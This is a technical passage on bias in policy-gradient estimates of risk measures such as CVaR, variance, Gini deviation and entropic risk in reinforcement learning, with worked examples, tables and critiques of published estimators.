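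For continuous returns, the distribution of U in the formula depends only on n and k, not on the policy. With a fixed batch size, the average estimate is therefore 1 − 1/(αn) times the exact gradient of a blend of CVaRs at tail levels around α, and the agent maximises that blend.

If CVaR is the whole objective, the multiplier only changes the step size. It matters more when the objective also includes the mean, as with the CVaR deviation, because CVaR then gets too little weight. The equivalent error for the variance penalty was a factor of (n − 1)/n. Here the number of episodes in the tail replaces n, so the error is 1/α times as large.

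In their main experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained an agent to play Tetris with α = 0.05 and batches of 1,000 games. The tail contained 50 games, so the shrinkage was only about 2%. They also ran a test with α = 0.01 and 200 games, which left two games in the tail. In that test, a version of the algorithm that deliberately sampled more bad games converged more than twice as fast as the standard one. They attribute this to lower noise, but with two games in the tail the standard estimator also loses about half of its gradient, which may account for some of the difference.

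### Do batches have to grow?

To prove that training converges to a local optimum of CVaR, Tamar and colleagues need the bias to vanish, so the batch size must keep growing, though it can grow slowly. If the step size at update i is 1/i, their bound allows a batch size of (log i)⁴. A bias of order 1/n would allow (log i)². At the thousandth update, these formulas give about 2,277 and 48 episodes, but the theory fixes only the growth rate, not the constant factor.

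In *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014), the version of the algorithm that estimates CVaR from batches also needs the batch size to grow. Cao and colleagues point out that when the number of simulations is limited, growing batches give more accurate estimates but fewer updates. They are discussing a different gradient method, which perturbs the parameters slightly in both directions and compares the two estimated risks. The bias of each risk estimate carries over into that gradient too.

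An agent that keeps its batch size fixed can still converge, but to an optimum of the blended objective. With hundreds of episodes in the tail, the difference from CVaR is likely to be small.

### Bias in the value and bias in the gradient

An agent can also use a batch to estimate CVaR itself, by averaging the αn lowest returns. This estimate is biased too, but its bias behaves differently from the gradient estimate's.

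The batch estimate of CVaR is too high on average. If a batch contains too few bad episodes, better ones fill its tail and raise the estimate. If it contains too many, the surplus lies outside the tail, so the estimate drops by a smaller amount.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this bias is at most of order B/√(αn), where B is the range of possible values. They work with losses, so their batch value underestimates the CVaR of the loss on average. They also proved that no better rate is possible in general, because some distributions with only two values attain it. For example, suppose α = 0.1 and the return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The true CVaR is 0, but the batch value averages 0.35 with ten episodes, 0.12 with a hundred and 0.04 with a thousand.

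The bias falls as 1/n if the quantile changes at a bounded rate as the tail level varies near α. This condition rules out a gap in the distribution near q, such as the one between 0 and 1 in the previous example. Returns spread uniformly between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition. Their true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.05, and the bias of the batch value is exactly (1 − α)/(2(n + 1)) whenever αn is a whole number.

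To compare this with the bias of the gradient, let the example have a policy parameter θ that tilts the uniform density towards higher returns, so that f(x) = 1 + θ(2x − 1). At θ = 0, the score is 2G − 1 and the true CVaR gradient is 0.0467. The table gives exact averages, and its last column uses a modified baseline, explained below.

| Episodes (n) | Episodes in the tail | Average batch CVaR | Average gradient estimate, usual baseline | Average gradient estimate, next return as baseline |
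|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0909 | 0 | 0.0758 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.0714 | 0.0216 | 0.0628 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0588 | 0.0362 | 0.0535 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0545 | 0.0414 | 0.0502 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0505 | 0.0461 | 0.0470 |
| True value | | 0.05 | 0.0467 | 0.0467 |

With ten episodes, the empirical quantile is the worst return. The only episode in the tail then has a weight of zero, so the gradient estimate is zero in every batch. The same happens whenever the number of episodes n is at most 1/α. The program runs without an error, but the CVaR term has no effect on training.

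In larger batches, the value is too high and the gradient is too small. At n = 100, the value is off by 9% and the gradient by 11%, but at n = 20 the errors are 43% and 54%.

Levy and colleagues found in image-classification experiments that the error from using small batches was already negligible at a batch size of ten. This doesn't show that ten episodes are enough in reinforcement learning, because in their setting the parameters change the loss on each image but not the distribution of images. The batch gradient is therefore an average of the gradients of the worst losses, which is not zero even if the tail contains only one image. It is also an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average batch CVaR. Training therefore optimises the average batch CVaR, and if that is close to the true CVaR for all parameters, the result will be close to optimal.

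Changing the policy changes how likely each episode is, but not its return. The usual CVaR policy gradient estimate differs from the gradient of the average batch value. In the uniform example with ten episodes, that gradient is 0.0758, while the usual estimate is zero.

The agent can restore the connection by using the (k + 1)-th smallest return as the baseline, instead of the k-th, and subtracting it from each of the k lowest. With all episodes except episode i fixed, let c be the k-th smallest return among the others. The average of the k lowest returns then depends on Gᵢ only through the smaller of Gᵢ and c. Since c is independent of Sᵢ, subtracting it adds no bias and leaves a weight of (Gᵢ − c)/k if Gᵢ is below c and zero otherwise. For an episode among the k lowest, c is the (k + 1)-th smallest return of the whole batch.

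When αn is a whole number, this version is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average batch CVaR. This makes the value bound of Levy and colleagues useful, because the policy with the highest average batch CVaR falls short of the best possible CVaR by at most that bound. The estimate is still biased for the true CVaR gradient, and in the uniform example it is too large by 62% with ten episodes and 8% with a hundred. But the agent can learn from it even when the tail contains only one episode.

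### Why an independent batch doesn't remove the bias

Splitting the batch removed the bias from the variance gradient, but estimating the quantile from separate episodes may not do the same for the CVaR gradient, because the quantile enters it in a different way.

The variance gradient is linear in the unknown mean, so an independent estimate of μ that is right on average gives a gradient that is right on average. For CVaR, an independent threshold q̂ leads to an average gradient of

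−(1/α) E[(q̂ − G)S, counting only episodes with G ≤ q̂].

The CVaR gradient estimate is a nonlinear function of the estimated quantile q̂, because moving the threshold changes both the weights and which episodes receive them. Errors above and below the true quantile therefore don't cancel exactly, so even an unbiased quantile estimate would generally give a biased gradient estimate.

In the uniform example, the function is 10(q̂²/2 − q̂³/3), which curves upwards near q = 0.1. If the agent estimates the quantile from ten separate episodes, the average gradient is 0.064 instead of the true 0.047, however many other episodes it uses for the rest of the estimate. With a hundred separate episodes, the average is 0.049. Splitting 100 episodes into two halves gives 0.052, which is about 11% too high, while the usual estimate is too low by about the same amount.

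The usual estimator already leaves one episode out. For any episode below q̂, the threshold q̂ is the (k − 1)-th smallest return among the *other* n − 1 episodes, so the episode's own return does not affect it. Leaving one episode out was enough to remove the bias from the variance gradient, but here it does not remove the curvature, and no fixed number of episodes removes the bias for all distributions.

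### Returns with few distinct values

The derivation assumed a continuous distribution, so that exactly a fraction α of episodes lie at or below the quantile. This assumption is false for many tasks, such as one where an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and fails with probability p.

If the failure probability p is smaller than α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the failures and some successes. CVaR is then 1 − p/α, and its gradient is −∇p/α. If p is larger than α, the worst fraction contains only failures, so CVaR is 0. With α = 0.1, for example, reducing the failure rate from 30% to 20% does not change CVaR. CVaR has a corner at p = α, so its gradient does not exist there.

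Luo and Delage say that researchers often overlook the vanishing gradient when they assume continuous rewards. The gradient vanishes whenever all the returns in the tail are equal, since each then equals the quantile and has a weight of zero. In the success-or-failure case with p above α, an estimate of zero or near zero is correct because the objective itself is flat. A better estimator would therefore not help an agent that starts with a high failure rate. Such an agent needs a larger α or a different objective, such as one that includes the mean.

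A different error can arise when p is below α. The quantile is then 1, so every episode satisfies G ≤ q, and the conditional expectation E[(G − q)S | G ≤ q] averages over all of them. The result is −∇p instead of −∇p/α, so at α = 0.1 the gradient is ten times too small. A program that averages over the episodes at or below the quantile would have this error. The batch estimator of Tamar and colleagues avoids it by dividing the sum by αn.

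Small batches still shrink the estimate. With α = 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, the estimate averages 38% of the true gradient with batches of 20 episodes and 94% with batches of 100. If a batch of 20 contains two or more failures, which is not unusual, the empirical quantile is 0 and the estimate is zero.

Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a very small amount of smooth noise to discrete returns so that their theorems apply. They consider the issue unimportant in practice and had no trouble in their Tetris experiments, where the rewards were discrete. But a game of Tetris can end with many different total scores, so the tail is unlikely to be flat. When the only outcomes are success and failure, noise makes the distribution continuous, but if p is above α, CVaR depends on the policy only through the noise. The gradient is then proportional to the size of the noise, so noise small enough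 to be harmless gives a gradient too small to train on.

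## Which risk measures can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of episodes?

A second independent episode removes the bias from the variance gradient, but no fixed number of episodes removes it for CVaR. A test from statistics explains the difference and determines which other risk measures can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of episodes. These other measures include several whose published estimators look unbiased but are not.

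### The degree of a quantity

Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, defines the degree of a quantity as the smallest number of independent observations that allows an unbiased estimate of it. The estimate must be right on average for every distribution in a large family, because the distribution that produced the data is unknown. The mean has degree 1, as does the expected value of any fixed function of one observation. The variance and the square of the mean have degree 2.

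Mixing two distributions gives a way to find the degree. Suppose each observation comes from distribution B with probability w and from distribution A otherwise, and take any estimator that uses two observations. Its average is

(1 − w)² T(A,A) + w(1 − w) [T(A,B) + T(B,A)] + w² T(B,B),

where T(A,B) is the estimator's average when the first observation comes from A and the second from B. None of the four T values depends on w, so the average is a polynomial in w of degree at most 2. With n observations, the same expansion gives a polynomial of degree at most n. If n observations are enough to estimate a quantity without bias, that quantity must therefore be a polynomial of degree at most n in w, whatever A and B are.

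Suppose each observation comes from B with probability w and from A otherwise, where A always gives 0 and B always gives 1. The expected value of any estimator that uses n independent observations is then a polynomial in w of degree at most n. The mean is w, so the squared mean is w², and one observation is not enough to estimate it without bias. The standard deviation is √(w(1 − w)), which is not a polynomial in w, so no fixed number of observations is enough to estimate it without bias.

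The lecture notes *Sufficiency and Unbiased Estimation* use this expansion to prove that if a symmetric function of the observations has mean zero under every distribution in a large enough family, it is zero almost everywhere. This gives another proof that symmetric unbiased estimates are unique. For observations with finitely many possible values, *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proves that d observations are enough to estimate any polynomial of degree d in the probabilities of those values, and fewer are not enough in general.

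A quantity must be a polynomial in w to have an unbiased estimator, but not every polynomial has one. *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (2018) proves, by matching coefficients, that a quantity linear in the mixing weight has no unbiased estimator.

The test also requires the family of return distributions to contain the mixtures. If returns are normally distributed, the usual batch standard deviation is too low on average by a factor that depends only on n, and dividing by this factor removes the bias. The test does not rule this out, because a mixture of two normal distributions is usually not normal. But the factor is wrong for other distributions, and the shape of an agent's return distribution is rarely known and changes as the agent learns.

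If a quantity is not a polynomial, corrections can reduce the bias without removing it. *Nonparametric estimates of low bias* (2010) constructs estimates whose bias shrinks as n^(−p) for a chosen p, using derivatives of the quantity with respect to the distribution. These estimates are unbiased when the quantity is a polynomial of degree up to p.

### From quantities to gradients

Ferguson and Halmos deal with properties of a distribution, but a short deduction extends their results to policy gradients. Suppose that a hidden coin at the start of each episode selects environment B with probability w and environment A otherwise. The agent can't see the coin, so it uses the same policy and the same formula for the score S in both environments. The expected value of anything it computes from n episodes is therefore a polynomial in w of degree at most n. The agent doesn't know w, so an unbiased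 gradient estimate must equal the true gradient on average for every w. This is possible only if the true gradient is also a polynomial in w of degree at most n.

For the variance, let the return in A always be 0. In B, the agent earns 1 with probability p, its parameter, and 0 otherwise. The overall probability of earning 1 is wp, so the variance is wp(1 − wp) and its gradient is w − 2pw². This gradient is quadratic in w, so an unbiased estimate needs at least two episodes, and the leave-one-out estimate shows that two are enough.

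For CVaR, return to the example where the return lies between 0 and 1 with density 1 + θ(2x − 1), and make this environment A. In B, the return is uniform between 1 and 2 whatever the agent does. As long as w is below 1 − α, the worst fraction α of episodes all come from A, and the quantile is α/(1 − w). The CVaR gradient at θ = 0 is then

α / (2(1 − w)) − α² / (3(1 − w)²).

This expression is not a polynomial in w, because w appears in the denominators. No fixed number of episodes is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate, even though the returns are continuous and their density at the quantile is positive.

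If a risk measure cannot be estimated without bias from n episodes, its gradient usually cannot be either. If n episodes gave an unbiased gradient estimate at every θ, integrating the gradient along a path between two policies would give the difference between their risks as a polynomial of degree at most n in w. The gradient can be easier to estimate only if the part of the risk that is not such a polynomial is the same for all policies.

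There is also a simple condition that guarantees an unbiased estimate. Suppose that the risk is the average of a fixed function h of m independent returns. As with pairs of episodes, the scores add up, so the gradient is

E[h(G₁, …, Gₘ)(S₁ + … + Sₘ)].

A batch of m episodes is then enough.

### The classification

The semideviation is the square root of the semivariance. The mean-median deviation is the average absolute distance from the median. The quantile range is the difference between a high and a low quantile. Entropic risk is (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], where β sets the attitude to risk. In the table, "None" means that no fixed number of episodes gives an unbiased estimate for all return distributions.

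| Quantity | Episodes needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | It is an average over single episodes |
| Expected utility, E[h(G)] with h fixed | 1 | It is an average over single episodes |
| Variance | 2 | The gradient contains the product μ∇μ |
| Gini deviation | 2 | It is an average over pairs of episodes |
| Standard deviation | None | The gradient divides by the unknown standard deviation |
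| Semivariance | None | The formula changes when μ passes a possible return |
| Semideviation | None | The gradient divides by the unknown semideviation |
| Mean deviation | None | The formula changes when μ passes a possible return |
| Mean-median deviation | None | The gradient depends on the unknown median |
| Quantile range | None | The gradient depends on two quantiles and the densities there |
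| CVaR and CVaR deviation | None | The gradient depends on the unknown quantile |
| Entropic risk | None | The gradient divides by the unknown E[exp(βG)] |

It is less obvious that the semivariance and the mean deviation cannot be estimated without bias, because both look like simple averages around μ. Suppose each episode comes from environment B with probability w and from A otherwise. A gives 1 with probability p = 0.25 and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 2. As w rises, the mean rises from 0.25 to 2 and passes 1 at w = 3/7. The gradient of the mean deviation with respect to p is (1 − w)(1 − 5w) before that point and −2w(1 − w) after it, and no single polynomial can equal both expressions. The semivariance has the same problem, because episodes with a return of 1 count as below average only after the mean has passed 1.

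A narrower family of return distributions can have a lower degree. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the mean deviation is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance, so two episodes are enough. This helps only if the returns are known in advance to be limited to 0 and 1.

Penalties on higher moments need more episodes. The third central moment, E[(G − μ)³], measures skewness and has degree 3, and the fourth has degree 4. For the variance, a constant factor corrects the bias from including each episode in the mean it is compared with, but Halmos pointed out that for moments above the third, no constant multiple of the batch's central moment is unbiased.

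### A direct gradient for the Gini deviation

Because the Gini deviation compares two independent returns, it is already the average of a fixed function of two episodes. Let G′ and S′ be the return and score of a second independent episode. The gradient is ½E[|G − G′|(S + S′)]. The terms with S and S′ are equal by symmetry, so

∇GD = E[|G − G′| S],

where GD is the Gini deviation. An agent with n episodes can estimate this by weighting each score by the average absolute distance between that episode's return and the other n − 1 returns. The estimate is unbiased for every n ≥ 2, and adding a constant to all returns doesn't change it.

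Luo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that computing the gradient from the original definition can be intractable. They started instead from a formula that expresses the Gini deviation through quantiles. In their 2025 comparison of nine measures, Luo and colleagues simplified the result to a formula equivalent to

∇GD = E[(2 max(G, G′) − G − b) S],

where b is an upper bound on the return.

This equals the direct formula up to a baseline. For any two numbers, |x − y| = 2 max(x, y) − x − y, so the direct weight is 2 max(G, G′) − G − G′. The only difference is that it subtracts G′ where the published weight subtracts b. Since G′ is independent of S and b is a constant, E[G′S] and E[bS] are both zero. Any b fixed in advance therefore gives the right average, even if it isn't an upper bound.

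In their experiments, however, Luo and colleagues set b to the largest return in the batch, which depends on the same episodes whose scores it multiplies. Call this return Gₘₐₓ. The scores of the n episodes add up to the score of the whole batch, so E[Gₘₐₓ(S₁ + … + Sₙ)] is the gradient of E[Gₘₐₓ]. The average of their estimate is therefore

∇GD − (1/n) ∇E[Gₘₐₓ].

An agent trained to maximise μ − λGD instead maximises μ − λGD + (λ/n)E[Gₘₐₓ], which adds a bonus for the best episode in each batch. In the 0/1 example at p = 0.25, the true gradient is 0.5, but the estimate averages −0.25 with two episodes and 0.42 with ten.

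The bias there shrinks quickly as the batch grows, because the largest return in a large batch is almost always 1. It shrinks more slowly when returns have no upper bound. If they are normally distributed and the parameter is their standard deviation, the estimate is too small by 24% with 12 episodes, 12% with 30 and 8% with 50. Luo and colleagues used these batch sizes, although their returns were not necessarily normal.

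The 2025 paper describes the 2023 estimator as biased and presents the new one as an improvement. The 2023 estimator also used the largest return in the batch, and a short calculation shows that its average is

∇GD − (1/(n − 1)) ∇(E[Gₘₐₓ] − μ).

With two episodes, this estimator always returns zero. With larger batches, its bias is about as large as that of the new estimator with b set to the batch maximum. Using absolute differences or replacing b with the leave-one-out mean avoids both problems, and the two changes give exactly the same weights.

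### Do only three of the nine measures have biased gradients?

According to the degree test, the gradients of the variance and the Gini deviation can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of episodes, but those of the standard deviation, semivariance, semideviation and mean deviation cannot. Luo and colleagues described the gradients of all six as unbiased in 2025, and concluded that only the mean-median deviation, the quantile range and CVaR deviation produce biased gradient estimates.

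The mean deviation shows where the argument goes wrong. Its gradient is

∇MD = E[|G − μ| S] − E[sgn(G − μ)] ∇μ,

where MD is the mean deviation and sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Luo and colleagues replaced μ with the leave-one-out mean Mᵢ and estimated ∇μ from a separate set of episodes. Mᵢ is independent of episode i and equals μ on average, so the replacement appears harmless.

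Replacing μ with Mᵢ is harmless for the variance, because the error in Mᵢ adds the same average excess to every squared distance. For the absolute value, the excess depends on G, so it can be correlated with the score. It is large when G is close to μ, because Mᵢ may then fall on either side of G, and small when G is far from μ. Replacing μ inside the sign function causes a further error.

With two episodes, each leave-one-out mean is simply the other return. One sign is then the opposite of the other, so the second term is zero, and what remains is

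½ |G₁ − G₂| (S₁ + S₂).

This is the two-episode estimate of the Gini gradient, so the program reduces the Gini deviation, not the mean deviation. In the 0/1 example at p = 0.25, the estimate averages 0.5, whereas the true mean-deviation gradient is 1. With n episodes, the average is 1 − 0.75ⁿ + 0.25ⁿ, or about 0.94 for n = 10.

The bias does not depend on ties between returns, so it also occurs with the continuous returns that Luo and colleagues assume. The two-episode argument holds for any distribution, and adding a little continuous noise to this example's two possible returns leaves the average estimate near 0.5 and the true gradient near 1. When returns are normally distributed and the parameter is their standard deviation, the estimate from n episodes averages √((n − 1)/n) times the true gradient. It is too small by 29% with two episodes, 5% with ten and 1% with fifty.

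The semivariance estimator also uses leave-one-out means and squares the distances, but it counts only episodes at or below the mean. Scores don't average to zero over those episodes alone, so the excess from estimating the mean no longer cancels. In the 0/1 example, this makes the estimate too small by 0.1875/(n − 1).

The next table gives exact averages for the 0/1 example at p = 0.25. For the mean deviation and semivariance, n includes only the episodes used for the leave-one-out means, not the separate set used to estimate ∇μ.

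| Estimator | True gradient | Average, n = 2 | Average, n = 10 | Average, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini deviation, absolute differences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gini deviation, b set to the batch maximum | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.425 | 0.500 |
| Mean deviation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Semivariance | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0.292 | 0.309 |

The standard deviation σ and the semideviation have a different problem. The gradient of σ is the variance gradient divided by 2σ, and the gradient of the semideviation is the semivariance gradient divided by twice the semideviation. An unbiased estimate of the variance does not give an unbiased estimate of 1/σ, because the function 1/√x is curved. With normal returns, the reciprocal of the batch standard deviation is too large on average by 9% with ten episodes and 1.6% with fifty. Computing the reciprocal from a separate batch makes it independent of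 the estimated variance gradient but does not remove this bias. If all the returns in a batch are equal, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible. In the 0/1 example, this happens in 5.6% of batches of ten because every episode fails.

The claim about the six measures is therefore not true in general. But in these examples, the errors in the mean deviation, semivariance and standard deviation are only a few percent with several dozen episodes or more. They matter more for proofs that require exactly unbiased gradients and for anyone who uses the formulas with very small batches.

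### Entropic risk and exponential utility

When the β in entropic risk is negative, low returns dominate the average of exp(βG), so an agent that maximises entropic risk avoids them. As Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, explain, for small β it is approximately μ + (β/2)Var(G). Setting β = −2λ therefore approximates the objective μ − λVar(G). The gradient of entropic risk is

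E[exp(βG) S] / (β E[exp(βG)]).

A single episode gives an unbiased estimate of the numerator, but the agent doesn't know the denominator. If a hidden coin selects the first of two environments with probability w, the numerator and denominator are both linear in w, so their ratio is generally not a polynomial in w.

Dropping the logarithm gives the exponential utility, (1/β)E[exp(βG)]. This is the expected value of a fixed function of the return, so exp(βG)S/β from one episode is an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Granados and Pacheco call this estimator unbiased in a discussion of entropic risk, but the formula they give is only proportional to the entropic gradient. The estimator's expected value is the entropic gradient multiplied by E[exp(βG)].

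If entropic risk is the whole objective, the average update still has the correct direction because the missing factor is positive. The logarithm and exponential utility also rank policies in the same order. But the factor can change greatly during training. With β = −0.1, exp(βG) is about 22,000 for a return of −100 and 1 for a return of 0. As returns improve from −100 to 0, steps with a fixed learning rate become about 22,000 times smaller relative to the entropic gradient. Subtracting a fixed constant from all returns before taking the exponential changes the overall scale but not this ratio.

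Granados and Pacheco demonstrated the numerical problem in CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained a network to predict the exponential of β times the return, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. When β was negative, the predictions and their gradients were almost zero; when β was positive, they were orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary value network. The agent learned an optimal policy for only one of the four values.

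They then had the network predict the logarithm of the exponential value, and normalised and clipped its gradient. This version learned optimal policies for all four values. The experiment used value networks rather than estimates from complete episodes, but both have to handle exponentials of long sums of rewards, and an unbiased estimate is of little use if these are too large or small for stable training.

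An agent with a batch can approximate the missing denominator for each episode by averaging exp(βG) over the other episodes. This average is independent of the episode's own return and score, so the expected estimate is the true gradient multiplied by a positive number, and is biased only in length. In the 0/1 example with p = 0.25 and β = −1, this number is 1.20 for two episodes and 1.01 for ten. Leaving the episode out works better than averaging over the whole batch. With a batch of one, the whole-batch average cancels the numerator, leaving S/β, which averages zero.

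### When does a wrong scale matter?

If the only objective is to minimise the standard deviation σ, the variance gradient can replace the standard-deviation gradient, because the same policy minimises both. The variance gradient is 2σ times the standard-deviation gradient, and multiplying the gradient of the whole objective by a positive number is equivalent to changing the learning rate. Estimating the variance gradient without bias takes only two episodes.

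The scale matters once the agent adds the risk to the mean return. The gradient of μ − λσ is

∇μ − (λ/(2σ)) ∇Var(G).

If an estimate of 1/σ is independent of the estimated variance gradient and is 9% too large on average, it has the same effect on the average update as making λ 9% larger. Using the variance gradient without dividing by 2σ changes the objective from μ − λσ to μ − λVar(G), which can favour a different policy. Multiplying the whole gradient by 2σ doesn't help, because σ then multiplies ∇μ instead.

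Entropic risk behaves similarly. If an agent adds the gradient of exponential utility to the gradient of the mean, the missing division by E[exp(βG)] changes the balance between them. In the earlier example with β = −0.1, this could make the risk term thousands of times too strong. The combined estimate would still be unbiased, but for a different objective, the average of G + (λ/β)exp(βG), where λ is the weight on the risk term. One episode is enough to estimate its gradient without bias because the objective is an expected utility. A designer can choose this objective, but the same value of λ won't necessarily produce the same caution as it would with entropic risk.

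When the risk is capped rather than given a fixed weight, the algorithm adjusts λ during training, so it can compensate for a risk gradient that is consistently too short by using a larger λ. It still needs an accurate estimate of the risk itself to check whether the policy satisfies the cap.

A wrong scale can matter even when the objective doesn't include the mean, as with the quantile range. The gradient of a single quantile has a factor of one over the density of returns at that quantile. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work on optimising a single quantile dropped this factor because it doesn't affect the gradient's direction. The gradient of the quantile range is the difference between two quantile gradients, and their densities usually differ, so dropping both factors changes the direction. Luo and colleagues therefore estimated the densities by smoothing the batch of returns,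 but the accuracy depends heavily on the batch size and the type of smoothing.

Sometimes a convenient scale makes an otherwise impossible estimate easy. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, μ/σ, has no unbiased gradient estimate from a fixed number of episodes. But multiplying its gradient by 2σ³ gives

2E[G²]∇μ − μ∇E[G²].

Every term is now a product of two expectations, so two episodes are enough. With returns G₁ and G₂ and the second episode's score S₂, an unbiased estimate is

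G₁G₂(2G₁ − G₂)S₂.

An agent that maximises only this ratio can follow the estimate without knowing σ, since the multiplier 2σ³ is positive. The cubes of raw returns may make the estimate very noisy, and this approach fails if the objective contains any other term.

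## Can an auxiliary variable replace the second sample?

The variance and CVaR gradients are hard to estimate because they depend on unknown values, μ for variance and the quantile q for CVaR. The agent can train the unknown value as an extra parameter alongside the policy. If this auxiliary variable is held fixed, one episode gives an unbiased gradient estimate. But until the variable reaches its correct value, the estimate is for the gradient of a slightly different objective.

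### Variance and CVaR as optimisation problems

For any number y, the average squared distance of the return from y is

E[(G − y)²] = Var(G) + (μ − y)².

The last term is zero at y = μ and positive everywhere else, so

Var(G) = min over y of E[(G − y)²].

CVaR has a similar formula, which Prashanth takes from a 2000 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev. Written for returns, it is

CVaR = max over ν of { ν − E[max(ν − G, 0)]/α }.

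Raising ν by a small amount raises the first term by the same amount and the second by that amount times P(G < ν)/α. The expression therefore increases until ν reaches the quantile q, where a fraction α of returns lies below ν, and then decreases. At ν = q the average shortfall E[max(q − G, 0)] equals α(q − CVaR), so the expression equals CVaR. For the five returns −10, 4, 6, 8 and 12 with α = 0.4, the expression equals −5 at ν = 0, −4 at ν = 8, and −3, the correct CVaR, anywhere between 4 and 6.

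Maximising μ − λVar(G) is the same as maximising E[G − λ(G − y)²] over both the policy and y. For a fixed y, this joint objective is the expected value of a fixed function of the return, so one episode gives unbiased estimates of both its gradients. The estimate is (G − λ(G − y)²)S for the policy and 2λ(G − y) for y. For CVaR, the policy estimate is −max(ν − G, 0)S/α, and the estimate for ν is 1 if the return is at least ν and 1 − 1/α if it is lower.

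The agent can ignore how the best y depends on the policy, because at the best y a small change in y has no first-order effect on the joint objective. The policy gradient with y fixed at μ is therefore exactly ∇μ − λ∇Var(G), and any point where the joint objective's gradients with respect to y and the policy parameters are both zero is also a stationary point of the original objective.

### The cost of lag

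In practice y follows μ with a delay. Expanding the square gives

E[(G − y)²S] = ∇Var(G) + 2(μ − y)∇μ.

The extra term makes the penalty pull the mean return μ towards y. When training goes well, μ rises and y lags below it, so the penalty holds μ back. Suppose the agent updates y by adding a(G − y) after each episode, and μ rises by δ per episode. The lag μ − y then settles at δ/a. With a = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the lag is 10, and if λ = 0.05, the extra term completely cancels the gradient of the mean. This can slow training considerably, but it doesn't stop it for good, because y catches up once μ stops rising.

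Random errors in y are less harmful. If y comes only from earlier episodes, it is independent of the current score, and the average gradient depends only on the average of y. The auxiliary variable is in effect a second sample from past policies. A leave-one-out mean serves the same purpose without the delay but needs a batch, so for the variance objective an auxiliary variable mainly helps agents that update after every episode.

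For CVaR, let u be the fraction of returns below the current ν. The policy gradient with ν fixed is u/α times the gradient of CVaR at tail level u. In the earlier example with uniform returns between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the true gradient is 0.047. With ν at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the agent follows a gradient of 0.012, and with ν at 0.2 it follows 0.173. If returns improve so quickly that they all exceed ν, the CVaR term stops affecting the policy until ν rises above the lowest returns.

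The size of each update to ν doesn't depend on how far ν is from its target. With step size a and α = 0.05, ν rises by a after each return at or above it and falls by 19a after each return below it. Multiplying all rewards by 100 therefore requires multiplying a by 100 to keep the same relative speed, whereas the update for y scales automatically. Random errors in ν also cause some bias, for the same reason that a quantile from a separate batch did. This bias fades only as a shrinks.

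### Which other measures have such a formula?

| Quantity | Formula | Best auxiliary values |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | min over y of E[(G − y)²] | y = μ |
| Standard deviation (σ) | min over y and s > 0 of E[(G − y)²]/(2s) + s/2 | y = μ, s = σ |
| Mean-median deviation | min over y of E\|G − y\| | y = the median |
| CVaR | max over ν of ν − E[max(ν − G, 0)]/α | ν = q |
| Entropic risk with β < 0 | max over ν of ν + (E[exp(β(G − ν))] − 1)/β | ν = the entropic risk |

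For the standard deviation, the joint objective lets the agent divide by the known s instead of the unknown σ. If σ has halved since s last matched it, the penalty is half as strong as it should be. If s comes close to zero, the updates become very large, so a program should keep s above a positive minimum.

For entropic risk, ν replaces the unknown denominator E[exp(βG)]. It also keeps the exponent β(G − ν) moderate as returns improve, which avoids most of the change in scale that affects exponential utility. A lagging ν still changes the length of the entropic gradient, but not its direction.

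The formulas for CVaR and entropic risk belong to the family of optimized certainty equivalents, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle described in 2007. Each member is the maximum over ν of ν + E[u(G − ν)], where u is concave, u(0) = 0, and u has slope 1 at zero (or a corner there, with 1 in the range between its left and right slopes). One can think of ν as an amount taken for certain and u(G − ν) as the value of the uncertain remainder. Setting u(x) = x − λx² gives the mean-variance objective. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the family to training under constraints.

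The mean deviation and the semivariance have no such formula. Minimising E|G − y| over y gives the median of G instead of the mean. For the semivariance, minimising E[max(y − G, 0)²] can push y below every return, where the expression is zero.

No other choice of function can turn the mean deviation or the semivariance into a single minimum or maximum of expected values. If w is again the probability that an episode comes from the second of two environments, the expected value of any fixed function of the return is a straight line in w. A minimum of straight lines can bend only downwards, and a maximum only upwards. In the earlier example where the mean passes a possible return at w = 3/7, both measures bend both ways. The mean deviation bends downwards on either side of that point, but its slope there jumps up from 0 to 0.5. The semivariance bends upwards at w = 0 and downwards just before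 w = 3/7.

The agent can still track the mean with y. For the mean deviation, it can weight the score by |G − y| − cG, where c is a running estimate of E[sgn(G − y)]. For the semivariance, the weight is max(y − G, 0)² + 2dG, where d estimates E[max(y − G, 0)] in the same way. Both weights give the right gradient on average once the estimates are correct. But the updates to the estimates and the policy no longer ascend a common objective, so the estimates need to adapt faster than the policy changes.

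### Two speeds

In their 2012 paper, Tamar and colleagues achieved this with two step sizes. After every episode, their algorithm updates a running mean y and a running variance v with step size a:

y ← y + a(G − y),
v ← v + a(G² − y² − v).

It then updates the policy with a smaller step size b, using the values of y and v from before the episode. The variance part of the update is (G² − 2yG)S, multiplied by λ and by a factor that is zero while v is below the cap and grows as v rises above it.

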